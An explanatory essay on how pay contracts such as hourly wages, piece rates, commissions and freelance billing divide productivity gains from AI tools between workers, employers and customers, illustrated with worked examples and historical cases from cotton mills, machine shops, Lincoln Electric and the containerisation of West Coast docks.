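# How pay structures decide whether workers or firms capture AI productivity gains

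## How a pay contract divides a productivity gain

Labour productivity is the amount a worker produces in an hour. It rises when the worker gets a better machine or method, and it has recently risen in many jobs because of artificial intelligence (AI) software that can draft a letter, suggest a reply to a customer or translate a page. Who first receives the money from the extra output depends on the worker's *pay structure*, the rule for calculating pay from work. Some workers are paid by the hour, others by the unit, sale or finished project, and employers chose most of these rules long before they were thinking about AI tools.

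Suppose a worker makes 10 units an hour, which could be pages, repaired phones or answered enquiries. Each unit adds $5 of value (what the customer pays, less the cost of materials), so an hour of work brings in $50. The worker earns $30 of this, either as an hourly wage or as $3 per unit, which are equal as long as output stays at 10. The other $20 covers equipment, premises and the owner's profit. Now an AI tool raises output to 12 units an hour. If the firm can sell the two extra units at the old price, the hour brings in $60, a gain of $10 to divide. Assume for now that the tool is free and that the worker is not working any harder.

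### Pay for time

A *time rate* is a fixed payment for each hour of work, regardless of how much the worker produces. At $30 an hour, the worker who now makes 12 units still earns $30. The employer used to keep $20 of the value of an hour's output and now keeps $30, so the whole gain goes to the employer by default.

Hourly pay is the most common arrangement in the United States. According to the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, 80.3 million American workers earned hourly rates in 2024, or 55.6% of all wage and salary workers, and 81.5 million did in 2025. Many of the 2025 group did professional or office work. A quarter of them, 20.4 million, were in management, professional and related occupations, including 5.8 million health practitioners and technicians and 1.4 million people in computing and mathematics. Another 10.5 million did office and administrative work. A good deal of the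 work that AI tools can speed up is therefore paid by the hour.

A *salary* is a fixed sum for each week, month or year in a job. Most of the remaining 44.4% of US employees presumably earn one, though that figure also includes people on other non-hourly terms. A salary resembles a time rate in that the employer again gets the full $10 if the worker makes 12 units an hour. But salaried staff often have more say over their pace. A worker who still makes 10 units an hour needs only 50 minutes to do so and gains the other ten, or 80 minutes over an eight-hour day. Economists call paid time not spent working *on-the-job leisure*. The firm gets no extra units and no extra $10, so if it looks only at its accounts, it may conclude that the tool does nothing.

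### Pay for output

The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies both hourly and salaried staff as time workers. It uses "incentive workers" only for people whose wages depend at least partly on productivity payments, such as piece rates, commissions and production bonuses.

A *piece rate* is a fixed payment for each unit of output. At $3 a unit, a worker who makes 12 units earns $36, which is $6 more than before, and the employer gets the remaining $4 of the gain. A *commission* is a percentage of the value of what the worker sells. A 60% commission, unrealistically high but chosen to match the piece rate, would also pay $3 on a $5 unit and $36 on 12 units. But if the unit's value drops to $4.50, the commission automatically falls to $2.70 and the worker earns $32.40, while the piece rate stays at $3 until someone changes it.

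Counting these workers is harder than counting hourly ones because many also have a base wage and definitions vary. Broadly defined, performance-related pay includes nearly any scheme that ties pay to results, including bonuses. Gittleman and Pierce (2013), in *How Prevalent is Performance-Related Pay in the United States*, estimated that nearly two-fifths of US working hours were in jobs with some pay of this kind, and that the share was falling. Piece rates alone must account for much less. They have declined steeply in developed countries, and performance pay has shifted towards bonuses and commissions and towards better-paid jobs. In retail, where commissions are familiar, a Bureau of Labor Statistics comparison found that salespersons in Savannah, Georgia, averaged $19.64 an hour with incentive-based pay and $11.06 without it. The gap doesn't show how a commission would change a given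 person's pay, because the category may include both people who sell cars and people who sell socks.

A contract can also combine base pay with piece pay. A worker paid $15 an hour plus $1.50 a unit earns $30 an hour at the old output of 10 units and $33 at the new output of 12. That is halfway between the $30 the worker would earn at the new output under a pure time rate and the $36 under a pure piece rate.

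### Freelancers, platforms and profit shares

Freelancers who charge by the hour can lose income when a tool speeds up their work, because they have no guaranteed hours. If a freelancer charges $30 an hour and the tool cuts the time for a 10-unit order from an hour to 50 minutes, the bill falls from $30 to $25. An employee on the same hourly rate loses nothing, because the employer has already bought the full hour. The freelancer can make up the $5 by filling the other ten minutes with paid work, if there is any.

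In a *fixed-price project*, the client and the freelancer agree on a total in advance. If they agree on $30 for the 10 units, the faster freelancer still collects $30 and has ten minutes left to rest or to sell to someone else. A freelancer with plenty of orders can earn $36 in a full hour, as much as the piece worker.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024) counted 11.9 million independent contractors in July 2023, a group that includes freelancers and consultants. They made up 7.4% of US employment, up from 6.9% in 2017, and 28.1% of workers in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. The count is based on workers' status and doesn't show how many bill by the hour and how many by the project, which would be the most useful thing to know about how an AI gain is divided.

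*Platform pay* is a payment that an online platform's algorithm calculates for each job it offers, such as a ride or a delivery. It resembles a piece rate, but the platform can offer $3 for one unit and $2.50 for the next without renegotiating. Estimates of how many people do platform work depend heavily on the time window. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012–2023*, which uses US tax records, finds that about 5.6 million people received tax forms for platform work by 2023, three times the number in 2019. Most of them probably did it on the side. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* reports survey results showing that 1.6% of adults had done platform work as their main job in the past week and 4.4% had done some within six months. Canada's figures are similar in size. Statistics Canada's *Working in the gig economy* reports that 468,000 people, or 1.7% of the population,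 had received pay from a platform or app in the year to December 2023, and about half of them made deliveries. The agency's 2024 figure was 675,000 people, or 2.3% of those aged 15 to 69, according to HRD's *Nearly 700,000 Canadians did digital platform work in 2024* (2025).

The last structure, *profit sharing*, gives workers part of the firm's profit, usually on top of a wage or salary. If the worker in the example earns $30 an hour plus a tenth of any extra profit, the extra $10 from the tool raises the worker's pay by $1. But the whole staff usually shares one pool. If only one worker in a hundred gets faster, that $1 is split a hundred ways, and the faster worker gets one cent.

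Cash profit sharing is rare in the United States. It was available to 6% of private-industry workers in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What types of nonproduction bonuses are available to workers?*. About 51% had access to some kind of nonproduction bonus, a cash payment that no formula ties to the individual's own productivity, such as a holiday, referral or retention bonus. These bonuses cost private employers an average of $1.37 per hour of work, or 2.9% of total compensation, so firms would have to make them much larger to pass on much of a large productivity gain to workers. Profit sharing appears more common in Europe. *Variable attitudes towards variable pay in Europe* reports it in around a third of establishments, but that figure comes from an older survey and counts workplaces, so the share of workers covered could be quite different.

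The table sets out how the example works under the main contracts.

| Contract | Work done with the tool | Pay | Change for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 an hour, employee | 12 units in 60 minutes | $30 | None |
| $3 a unit | 12 units in 60 minutes | $36 | $6 more |
| $15 an hour plus $1.50 a unit | 12 units in 60 minutes | $33 | $3 more |
| Salary worth $30 an hour | 10 units in 50 minutes | $30 | Ten minutes of paid free time |
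| $30 an hour, freelancer | 10 units in 50 minutes | $25 | $5 less, ten minutes unpaid |
| Fixed price of $30 | 10 units in 50 minutes | $30 | Ten minutes to use or sell |

### Dollars and percentages

*Pass-through* is the share of the money value of a productivity gain that reaches the worker as higher pay. Under the $3 piece rate, the worker receives $6 of the $10 gain, so pass-through is 60%. Pay rises from $30 to $36, which is a 20% increase and matches the increase in output. The worker therefore receives the same 60% of the total value after the tool arrives ($36 of $60) as before ($30 of $50). Readers can mistake the equal growth in pay and output for a sign that the worker got the whole gain, or the 60% pass-through for a sign that the firm's share has grown.

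A simple formula connects the two measures:

pass-through = (percentage rise in pay ÷ percentage rise in output) × the worker's original share of the value

Under the piece rate, this is 20 ÷ 20 × 0.6, or 60%. Under the mixed contract, where pay rises by 10%, it is 10 ÷ 20 × 0.6, or 30%. The formula holds as long as the unit price does not change.

The economists Makridis and Johnston used records covering over 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024 to compare industries within the same state that were more or less exposed to generative AI, based on their pre-pandemic mix of occupations. Industries one standard deviation more exposed, a sizeable difference, had about 10% more output by 2024 and a 4.8% higher wage bill. The wage bill rose about half as much as output in percentage terms, but because wages make up only about 60% of output, workers got about 29 cents of each extra dollar (4.8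 ÷ 10 × 0.6).

Even this overstates the rise in a typical person's pay. Employment in the more exposed industries rose by 3.9%, so most of the increase in the wage bill went to additional workers. Pay per worker rose by about 1%, consistent with a separate estimate by Makridis and Johnston of a 1.0–1.1% rise in hourly wages, while output per worker rose by nearly 6%. Applying the formula to pay and output per worker gives roughly 9 cents per dollar. This calculation is rough, because new hires may earn less than existing staff and pull the average down, but it suggests that labour's share of the gain and the individual worker's share can differ widely.

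### Resetting the rate

The table shows the *first split*, the division of the gain while the existing contract stays in place, which may not be for long. An employer who notices that piece workers are earning $36 may lower the rate to $2.50 per unit, which is called a *rate cut*. Twelve units then earn $30, and the worker loses the $6 gain. The employer may see this as a routine adjustment, since a competitor with hourly staff already pays $2.50 for the labour in each unit ($30 divided by 12). But the worker is now worse off than at the start, because the old pace of 10 units would earn only $25. Workers who expect a rate cut may hold back output from the start, which economists call the *ratchet effect*.

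Other contracts can be reset too. A manager can raise the salaried worker's target to 12 units, which uses up the ten free minutes. A client who learns that the job takes 50 minutes can ask for a lower fixed price. Resets can also favour the worker. An employer may share the gain through a raise, and the freelancer who lost $5 can try charging $36 an hour, which restores the bill for 10 units to $30 if the client accepts.

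Employers can reset pay without changing the headline rate. Quartz cites Aaron Terrazas, formerly chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, on employers who leave base salaries alone but trim benefits, cut bonuses or add duties without adding pay. In the same article, Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School gives the example of a junior law associate who could once demand 20% of billings but now takes 10%, because the firm can point to AI as the alternative. If billings doubled, the associate would earn the same as before. Both examples are experts' illustrations, without data on how many employers do this.

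How easily an employer can reset pay depends on who else has to agree. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Employee Earnings and Hours, Australia* (2026) reports that individual arrangements set the pay of 38.5% of employees in May 2025, and collective agreements set the pay of 34.6%. An employer can settle a new rate with one person under an individual arrangement, but under a collective agreement it generally has to bargain with a union or with the workforce as a group, and may have to wait until the agreement expires.

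### Customers, rivals and the tool's seller

The market responds more slowly, as rival firms buy the same tool, new firms enter, and prices start to fall. In the example, an employer needs $20 an hour for equipment, premises and a normal profit. If it also pays a worker $30 an hour, it can cover the $50 total by selling the 12 units made in that hour for about $4.17 each instead of $5. If competition pushes the price that low, the entire $10 gain goes to customers.

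At that price, a firm that still pays $3 a unit loses money. Its workers make 12 units, which sell for $50, and are paid $36, leaving $14 to cover $20 of other costs. The firm has to cut the rate to $2.50 or close. So an employer that cuts the rate is sometimes passing on a loss, because the gain has already gone to customers, rather than taking the gain for itself.

The company that sells the tool also wants a share. Suppose it charges $4 for each hour of use. An employer with hourly staff pays the $4 and keeps $6 of its $10 gain, so it would still benefit at any fee below $10. An employer on the $3 piece rate gains only $4 before the fee, so it has no reason to buy. The pay structure therefore affects which firms adopt the tool as well as how they divide the proceeds. The freelancer who bills by the hour has the weakest reason to buy it, at least when orders are short, because the tool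 costs money and also takes $5 off the bill.

### Why competition should make the contract irrelevant

There is a serious argument that none of these contract details matter in the long run. In the textbook account, as Gittleman summarises it, everyone in the labour market knows each worker's marginal product, meaning the extra output from employing that worker. Competition among employers then makes pay equal to the value of this output, because if one employer pays less, a rival can profitably offer more.

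In the example, the hourly worker produces $60 of value an hour and earns $30, which leaves the employer $30 when it needs only $20. A rival with the same tool can offer $31 and still keep more than it needs. Employers outbid each other until the wage reaches $40 and they keep only the necessary $20. The same competition raises the piece rate to about $3.33, so a worker who makes 12 units an hour also earns $40. If the price of a unit has meanwhile dropped to $4.17, the hourly wage settles at $30 and the piece rate at $2.50, and the two workers again earn the same. Firms that pay by the piece and firms that pay by the hour compete for the same workers, so neither can stay far from the going rate.

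This argument does not imply that workers will get the gain. Pay ends up nearer $40 if people who can do the job with the tool are scarce, and nearer $30 if they are plentiful. If the tool is so good that someone with no training can make 12 units an hour, pay may fall below $30. Pay depends on the worker's *outside option*, the pay available from the best alternative job. A tool that raises output at only one firm does not raise the outside option, so that firm can keep paying $30 and earn a *rent*, profit above what it needs to stay in business. Some firms pass part of such profits on to their staff, which economists call rent sharing.

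Real labour markets differ from the textbook result for several reasons. Gittleman points out that a worker's marginal product can be hard to determine, that employers may be unsure of a worker's ability, and that effort can depend on the wage. AI probably makes marginal product harder to measure. A manager who sees a worker produce 12 units instead of 10 cannot easily tell how much of the increase another worker with the same tool would have produced, and much office work has no countable unit.

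Changing jobs also has drawbacks. If a move would leave a worker the equivalent of $5 an hour worse off, through lost seniority, a longer commute or the need for a new licence, their current employer can pay $35 an hour when rivals offer $40 and still keep them. In a town with a single hospital, a nurse may have no rival offer. Economists use the term monopsony for this kind of power over wages, where one or a few employers do most of the hiring.

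Makridis and Johnston's findings fit this account. They divided US states by how often workers changed jobs before AI tools spread. In high-turnover states, employment grew in the industries most exposed to AI. In low-turnover states, it did not grow measurably, and wage gains were smaller. The estimated wage effects were much larger when they counted people who moved into better-paid occupations, which suggests that many workers gained by moving rather than by getting a raise in the same job. Output and employment began to rise in 2021, but wages did not rise until 2022, a delay Makridis and Johnston attribute partly to the timing of wage bargaining.

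These findings call for caution because the study measures exposure to AI rather than its use, and it cannot separate hourly workers from piece workers. 2021 is also early for AI tools to have changed whole industries, and the data stop in 2024, when the tools were far weaker than they are now. Makridis and Johnston leave open whether firms will keep 71 cents of each extra dollar or eventually lose it to competition.

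The longer a piece rate lasts after a tool raises output, the more the worker gains. At 2,000 hours a year, a piece worker who keeps a $3 rate for three years earns $36,000 more over that period than an hourly worker doing the same job with the same tool, even if the market has made their pay equal again by the fourth year.

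## Cotton mills and machine shops: piece rates after new machines

For most of the nineteenth century, cotton manufacturers and their workers argued about what should happen to piece rates when better machines arrived. Cotton mills are a useful first case because their output was easy to count, the machines kept improving, and in England the two sides eventually wrote down rules for dividing the gain.

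### Weavers in Lowell

In 1802, an American weaver worked a single handloom. By 1902, a weaver minded seven or eight power looms and produced over 25 times as much comparable cloth in an hour (Bessen, 2008, *More Machines or Better Machines?*). Weavers were paid by the piece, but their hourly pay did not rise 25-fold, because the payment per yard fell. Unskilled wages, a rough guide to what a weaver could earn elsewhere, rose by a factor of 2.3 over the century. If weavers' pay kept pace with those wages, the payment per yard fell by about 90%.

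Better machines explain only part of the extra output. A power loom stops when a thread breaks or the shuttle runs out of yarn, and stays idle until the weaver gets to it. New weavers might keep a loom running only 20% of the time. Experienced weavers made fewer mistakes and spotted trouble sooner, so they could look after more looms. Bessen estimates that the century's main inventions, when mills first installed them, accounted for about a doubling of the looms per weaver. The number actually rose sevenfold, and Bessen attributes much of the difference to learning on the job.

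In 1842, textile firms in Lowell, Massachusetts, gave each weaver three looms instead of two. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, links this to a change in the workforce. Until then, most weavers were literate farm women who stayed only for a time. Afterwards, the mills increasingly hired local people, including Irish workers and workers who could not read. Literate workers learned the technology faster, but local workers stayed longer, which gave the mills more time to recover the cost of training them.

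If the third loom ran as well as the first two, a weaver's output rose by half. Cutting the rate per yard by a third would then have kept her daily pay the same, and any smaller cut would have given her part of the gain. The weavers' share was probably small at first. Abbott Lawrence, a Massachusetts mill owner, put the average daily pay of women in the Lowell mills at 50 cents in 1842 and 54 cents in 1846, an 8% rise from a slump. These averages cover all the women in the mills, so weavers' pay may have risen somewhat more, though hardly by 50%.

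One likely reason is that rival mills had little reason to bid for an experienced weaver who would soon go home. That changed as the workforce became permanent and more skilled. Bessen finds in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* that weavers' skills grew substantially as mills automated more of their tasks.

English cotton spinning gives a better idea of how long wages took to rise. According to Huberman's *When Piece Rates Work* (1995), productivity grew by about 2% a year from 1830 to 1850, or nearly 50% in all, while earnings stagnated because firms cut rates whenever they could. From 1870 to 1913, when most spinners worked under a negotiated price list, their real earnings grew by about 1.5% a year, slightly faster than productivity.

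### The Lancashire price lists

Spinners in Lancashire, the centre of the English cotton industry, made yarn on mules, long machines with hundreds of spindles on a moving carriage. Each spinner had assistants called piecers, who joined broken threads. A longer mule let each spinner make more yarn, and mules for fine yarn grew from about 144 spindles in 1790 to 600 in the 1820s and 1,200 by the late 1830s.

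Spinners wanted the same price per pound of yarn on every mule, partly because a longer one was heavier to work. Employers replied that they would then have little reason to buy longer mules, since the workers would take the whole gain. In Bolton, which specialised in fine yarn, a price list that existed by 1813 made no allowance for the length of the mule. After a bitter strike in 1822 and 1823, the employers won a new list that paid lower rates on longer mules.

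A Manchester list of 1829, modelled on Bolton's, shows how the discounts worked. For one grade of yarn, it set a price of 5 pence a pound on a mule with 300 spindles and 4 pence on a mule with 468. If output rose in proportion to the 56% increase in spindles, the spinner earned 25% more before paying the piecers, and the employer paid a fifth less per pound of yarn. The price did not fall further above 468 spindles, so spinners on longer mules kept much more of the gain. Employers had reasons to agree to such terms. Huberman (1991) used the records of M'Connel and Kennedy, a leading Manchester firm, to show that its spinners would not increase output without a share of the gains.

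Oldham, which spun coarser yarn, adopted a different kind of list in 1872, after a strike of 20,000 workers at about 200 mills. The list started from a weekly wage rather than a price per pound. The mill and the union worked out how much yarn a mule of a given length and speed would normally produce, then divided the standard wage by that amount to get the piece rate. *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (Chapman, 1904) reproduces an entry for mules of 1,380 spindles. The standard wage was about 75 shillings a week for the whole team, of which the spinner got just over half. An extra dozen spindles added only twopence to the total, nearly all of it for the spinner. This was a 0.2% increase in the team's pay for 0.9% more spindles, so on long mules most of the gain from additional length went to the employer.

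The list had a more generous rule for faster machines. When mules ran faster than three draws (outward and return trips of the carriage) in 50 seconds, wages rose by half the percentage increase in output. If a mill sped up its mules from that threshold to three draws in 40 seconds, it would get 25% more yarn. The team's pay would rise by 12.5%, from 75 shillings to about 84, and the employer's labour cost per pound of yarn would fall by 10%. A pure piece rate would have raised pay by 25% and left the labour cost per pound unchanged. The rule works like the mixed contract of half base pay and half piece pay.

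The Bolton list had no such rule, and by the 1880s it no longer cut prices on the longest mules, so on paper its spinners captured almost all of the gain. Huberman reports that labour costs per pound, as the lists set them, fell by 15% in Oldham between 1876 and 1907 but by only 2% in Bolton. Investment grew faster in coarse spinning, as one would expect, but Bolton's employers kept investing too, and the town's spindles increased by 75% between 1882 and 1913. Huberman argues that they did so because they counted on spinners to work harder on the new mules and so spread the fixed costs over more yarn.

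Chapman warns against reading either list too literally. Under the Oldham list, employers tended to benefit first from better machines or cotton, because the mill set its piece rates to produce the standard wage. The workers could then complain that the new speed meant more work and win an allowance, or press for a higher standard wage. Bolton's list referred to the speed "usually run" at each mill, which caused many disputes. One mill had been spinning small quantities of a certain yarn slowly to avoid adjusting the machine. When a large order came in, it raised the speed. The spinners argued that the slow speed was the usual one and claimed the whole benefit of the increase.

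Part of the spinners' apparent gain was payment for extra effort. After adjusting for shorter hours, Huberman finds that spinners' pay in Oldham rose by 32% between 1870 and 1900. About 5 points came from higher list rates, 15 from the workers' share of productivity gains and 12 from harder work. The last figure is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it is the least certain. Employers also lowered the reward for effort without changing the list rates, by buying cheaper cotton that broke more often and gave the team more work for the same price per pound.

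The gain also did not reach the whole team. A spinner might have a generous piece rate, but the piecers working on the same mule in practice received a fixed weekly wage. If he drove them harder, he collected the additional piece earnings, even when they did much of the extra work.

### How the lists held, and where they didn't

The lists survived partly because they stopped employers from undercutting one another. No owner could win orders by cutting piece rates if every mill in the district paid the same ones. By the 1890s the Bolton and Oldham lists covered about three quarters of Lancashire's cotton spinners. Rates could move with trade, but an agreement of 1893 limited them to one change a year of at most 5%, and the underlying list did not change.

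Local pressure helped too. Newspapers published the names of firms that kept or broke their agreements, and a report from the slump of 1847–48 identified a Bolton firm, Knowles, known as a rate cutter for 35 years. In the mid-1890s, a mill in Darwen, a coarse-spinning town, started making fine yarn and paid for it under the Oldham list, which set lower rates for that work. Its spinners demanded Bolton prices. Most other employers in the region sided with the spinners, and the mill went back to coarse yarn.

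The Spectator (1910), reviewing the work of the statistician G. H. Wood, reported that cotton unions welcomed faster machines and penalised employers who would not install them. Workers had a reason to want the machines if they expected to keep half the gain.

Fall River, Massachusetts, had the same kind of mules as Lancashire, and many of its spinners had emigrated from there. But price lists mattered much less in Fall River, and employers kept cutting rates throughout the century. The historian William Lazonick, on whom Huberman draws, described Fall River's spinners as moving readily between mills, regions and occupations. Firms therefore had little reason to build a reputation with spinners who would soon leave, and the spinners might not stay long enough to benefit from defending a list.

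The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the lists. Another historian, Isaac Cohen, attributes the difference to Fall River employers' ability to defeat the union, which would explain both the missing lists and the rate cuts. Fall River's spinners were also better paid than Lancashire's, because a strong man had more alternatives in the United States. Lists protected a worker's share of each improvement at the mill, but having good alternatives elsewhere could be worth more to him.

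Lancashire's stability also had a drawback. The lists applied to mules, so when ring spinning, a rival technology, became available, switching to it would have required both sides to renegotiate everything. Fall River adopted ring spinning smoothly. Huberman thinks the lists kept mules competitive for longer than was desirable, though he rejects the stronger claim that they ruined the industry.

### Rate cutting in machine shops

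American metalworking shops seldom had anything like a district list. The historian Daniel Nelson, whom Huberman quotes, found that manufacturers who introduced piece work were tempted to cut the rate as soon as workers earned much more than their old day wage. Medicare's cut to the units in which it measures physicians' work and the lower rates translators get for post-editing are similar, more recent practices.

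Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management, was a foreman at the Midvale Steel works in Philadelphia around 1880. He saw machinists working well below the pace they could manage, which he called soldiering, and he blamed the employers' habit of cutting piece rates. Taylor wrote that workers whose rates had been cut two or three times after they sped up became determined to prevent further cuts, and holding back was the obvious way to do it.

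Taylor, the best-known critic of rate cutting, proposed timing each job and setting its rate scientifically so that nobody would need to revise it. Yet in one of his own examples, he cut the rate by 30% even for workers who met his target. Machinists had been turning four or five steel forgings a day at 50 cents each. Taylor decided that ten were possible and set a rate of 35 cents each for those who reached ten and 25 cents for those who did not. A machinist who went from five forgings to ten earned $3.50 a day instead of $2.50, a 40% raise for twice the output. A machinist who stayed at five earned $1.25, half his former pay.

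The engineer Frederick Halsey had proposed a gentler solution in 1891. Under the *Halsey premium plan*, the employer sets a time for a job, pays the hourly wage for the time actually taken, and adds a fraction of the wages saved. Suppose the job is allowed 10 hours at $30 an hour, and the worker finishes in 8. The worker earns $240 for those hours and, if the fraction is a third, another $20 from the $60 saved, for a total of $260. A piece rate based on the same 10 hours would have paid $300 however long the job took.

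| Time taken | Time rate | Piece rate | Halsey plan, one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| 8 hours | $240 ($30 an hour) | $300 ($37.50 an hour) | $260 ($32.50 an hour) |
| 5 hours | $150 ($30 an hour) | $300 ($60 an hour) | $200 ($40 an hour) |

Under the piece rate, an employer still pays $300 for the job when the worker earns $60 an hour, so a cut looks attractive. Under Halsey's plan the job already costs only $200, so the employer gains less by cutting pay and can more easily keep the promise to leave the plan alone. The worker accepts a smaller share in exchange for a better chance of keeping it. But the plan still lets the employer shorten the allowed time, and a worker who expects that will still take 10 hours.

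Workers held back output even without a union. Stanley Mathewson's *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* (1931) documented more than 200 instances at about 100 workplaces, and fear of rate cuts was a common reason. The count does not measure how much output American industry lost, but it makes it hard to blame union rules for the practice.

The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in a machine shop for eleven months in 1944 and 1945, and described the shop in a 1952 article about quotas and "goldbricking". The firm guaranteed 85 cents an hour and paid piece rates above that. On well-priced jobs, the operators stopped at about $1.25 an hour, although they could have made more, and spent the remaining time idling or talking. On badly priced jobs, where $1.25 was out of reach, they slowed down and took the guarantee.

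A colleague told Roy that if he exceeded the quota of $1.25 an hour and turned in $1.50, the methods department would retime the job and halve the price. Working at the $1.50 pace would earn an operator an extra $2 over an eight-hour shift. After the cut, the same pace would earn only 75 cents an hour, so he would fall back on the 85-cent guarantee, 40 cents an hour below the quota. In the first shift after the cut he would lose $3.20, more than the $2 he had gained. One wartime shop may not be typical, and the operators may have exaggerated how quickly management would act, but the firm lost the output because they believed the cut would come.

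### Why workers disbelieve the promise

An employer's promise not to cut the rate often fails. Suppose the worker from the earlier example, who makes 10 units an hour at $3 each, discovers a method that produces 12. Each unit adds $5 of value.

- If the worker hides the method, the worker earns $30 an hour and the firm keeps $20.
- If the worker uses it and the firm leaves the rate alone, the worker earns $36 and the firm keeps $24.
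- If the worker uses it and the firm cuts the rate to $2.50, the worker earns $30 for 12 units and the firm keeps $30.

Both sides prefer that the worker reveal the method and the firm keep its promise, rather than that the method stay hidden. But once the worker has revealed it, the firm can get another $6 an hour by breaking its promise. A worker who foresees this keeps the method secret. Huberman describes the early cotton mills in these terms.

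A firm that expects to deal with the same workers for years has more to lose. Suppose new jobs arrive regularly, each with its own rate, and workers who suffer one cut hide their methods on every later job. By cutting, the firm gains $6 on the current job and then loses $4 on each one that follows ($24 less $20). Let *d* be the value the firm places today on a dollar from the next job, allowing for the chance that there won't be one. Keeping the promise pays if

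4*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 6, which means *d* ≥ 0.6.

The firm has to value a dollar from the next job at 60 cents or more. A stable mill in Bolton might well do so, but a new mill with high turnover or a manager who expects to leave next year might not.

Robert Gibbons showed in 1987 that the problem with piece rates is worse when the firm cannot see how difficult a job is. High output earns the worker more money today, but the firm also infers from it that the job is easy and lowers the rate later. The firm could offer a large bonus now to make up for the future cut, but then someone with a hard job could strain for a short time to collect the bonus and leave before the new rate arrives. Macleod and Kenemoto, in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers*, summarise the result as showing that every piece-rate contract is inefficient under these conditions.

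Competition can force even a patient firm to break its promise not to cut piece rates. Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that in a competitive environment it is inevitable that firms cut rates and workers hide better methods. When a new method spreads, a rival can start up using it and pay its workers a lower piece rate from the beginning. The rival can then charge less and draw customers away, and once prices have fallen, a firm still paying the old rate must cut it or close. Piece rates can work where firms are sheltered from this competition, and Carmichael and Macleod cite the Lancashire mills as evidence.

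Other research seems to point the opposite way. MacLeod and Kanemoto show that competition for experienced workers can make piece rates efficient, and *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found much the same in experiments. Participants held back a good deal of output when employers did not have to compete for workers, but this ratchet effect almost disappeared under competition, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

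I think these models suggest that a worker's protection from rate cuts depends on whether a rival firm can copy the gain or has to hire the person behind it. An unusually quick worker would be just as quick at another employer, so a firm that cuts the rate may lose the worker. A better drill or an easily taught method doesn't protect the worker in this way, because a rival can buy the drill or teach the method to someone else. MacLeod and Kanemoto suggest that this may be why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less so in manufacturing.

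### Lincoln Electric

Carmichael and Macleod's other case is Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio. The company introduced piece rates in 1915 and has kept them for more than a century. Its recruitment notice for a scheme that began in September 2021 still covers piece-work vacancies in Cleveland.

The company has several of the features that the theory requires. Its long record gives workers a reason to believe that it will treat them as it treated their predecessors. It has also had an elected advisory board since James Lincoln took over management in 1914, and the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History describes meetings every two weeks with representatives from each department. The teaching notes *Working and careers at Lincoln Electric* suggest that the board lets workers tell managers directly about mistakes that could otherwise destroy trust. This helps when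 workers cannot tell whether a new rate is a correction or a broken promise.

Since 1934, Lincoln Electric's workers have received a yearly bonus on top of their piece earnings. The bonus was already famous ten years later. Fortune's *Mr. Lincoln's formula* (1944) recounts that Bill Jack, whose Cleveland firm paid enormous wartime bonuses, could think only of Lincoln Electric when he was pressed at a congressional hearing to name another company that paid as much.

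Lincoln is encouraging but weak evidence for the theory. It is one firm, and researchers chose it because its system had lasted. Firms that made the same promise and then went out of business or dropped the promise attract fewer case studies. Lincoln's high pay may also have attracted unusually productive people, so some of the output could reflect who worked there rather than how much they trusted the rates.

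Lincoln's promise protects only what workers gain through their own speed and skill on existing equipment, because the company changes its piece rates after technological changes. A Lincoln worker who gets a faster machine can expect a new rate. Any share of the machine's gain then has to come through a bonus whose size the company decides.

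## Dockworkers and containers: royalties and buyouts

In the 1950s, most cargo crossed American docks piece by piece. Dockworkers, also called longshoremen, stacked sacks and crates into a load, a winch lifted it aboard, and other dockworkers stowed it in the hold. Forklifts and pallets were speeding this up, and shipping lines were starting to use containers, steel boxes that a crane can move from ship to truck without anyone handling the contents. Dockworkers earned an hourly wage, so by default their employers would have kept the whole gain, and many dockworkers would have lost their jobs.

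Dockworkers' unions on both coasts bargained for part of the gain from containers. The West Coast union gave up its work rules in exchange for a fixed sum, while the East Coast union won a charge on each ton of containerised cargo.

### The West Coast buyout

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) represented Pacific coast dockworkers, and the Pacific Maritime Association bargained for the employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) describes the rules that the employers wanted to remove. For many goods, a load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Dockworkers had to move cargo from its pallet to the pier and then onto another pallet before it could go aboard. Each hatch customarily had eight workers, four of whom rested while the other four worked.

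From the early 1950s, the employers offered to share the gains from mechanization. In 1959, they agreed to pay $1.5 million into a fund in return for permission to introduce labour-saving devices, but gang sizes stayed the same. In May 1960, they changed their approach and offered a guaranteed wage in exchange for freedom to organize the work as they chose. The two sides then had to agree on what the employers were buying and for how much.

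The union and employers settled in October. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) required employers to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, bringing the fund to $29 million. In return, the union gave up the double handling of pallets and accepted a minimum of four workers in the hold, or six for unloading and eight for loading when cargo still had to be moved by hand. The old weight limit now applied only to loads that longshoremen built in the old way. The union kept a ban on "speed-up", but the agreement defined this as an onerous workload for an individual, so extra output from machines or from dropping the old rules did not count.

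Part of the fund guaranteed workers a minimum number of hours' pay a week. The rest paid for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement, and death and disability benefits. The guarantee applied only when new methods reduced the available work, so it did not cover work lost to a slump in trade. If the money ran short, all benefits would shrink in proportion. Employers also promised that higher productivity would not lead to layoffs of fully registered workers.

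The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that productivity rose sharply after the agreement, especially in the late 1960s as containers spread. The number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell 31%, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. Limits on hiring softened the effect on regular workers because the workforce could shrink as people retired.

The fund was modest. Its $5 million a year, divided among about 16,400 people, came to roughly $300 each per year, or 15 cents an hour for someone who worked 2,000 hours a year. A separate wage agreement in 1962 raised hourly pay by 44 cents over three years, nearly three times as much, though dockworkers would probably have won some raise anyway.

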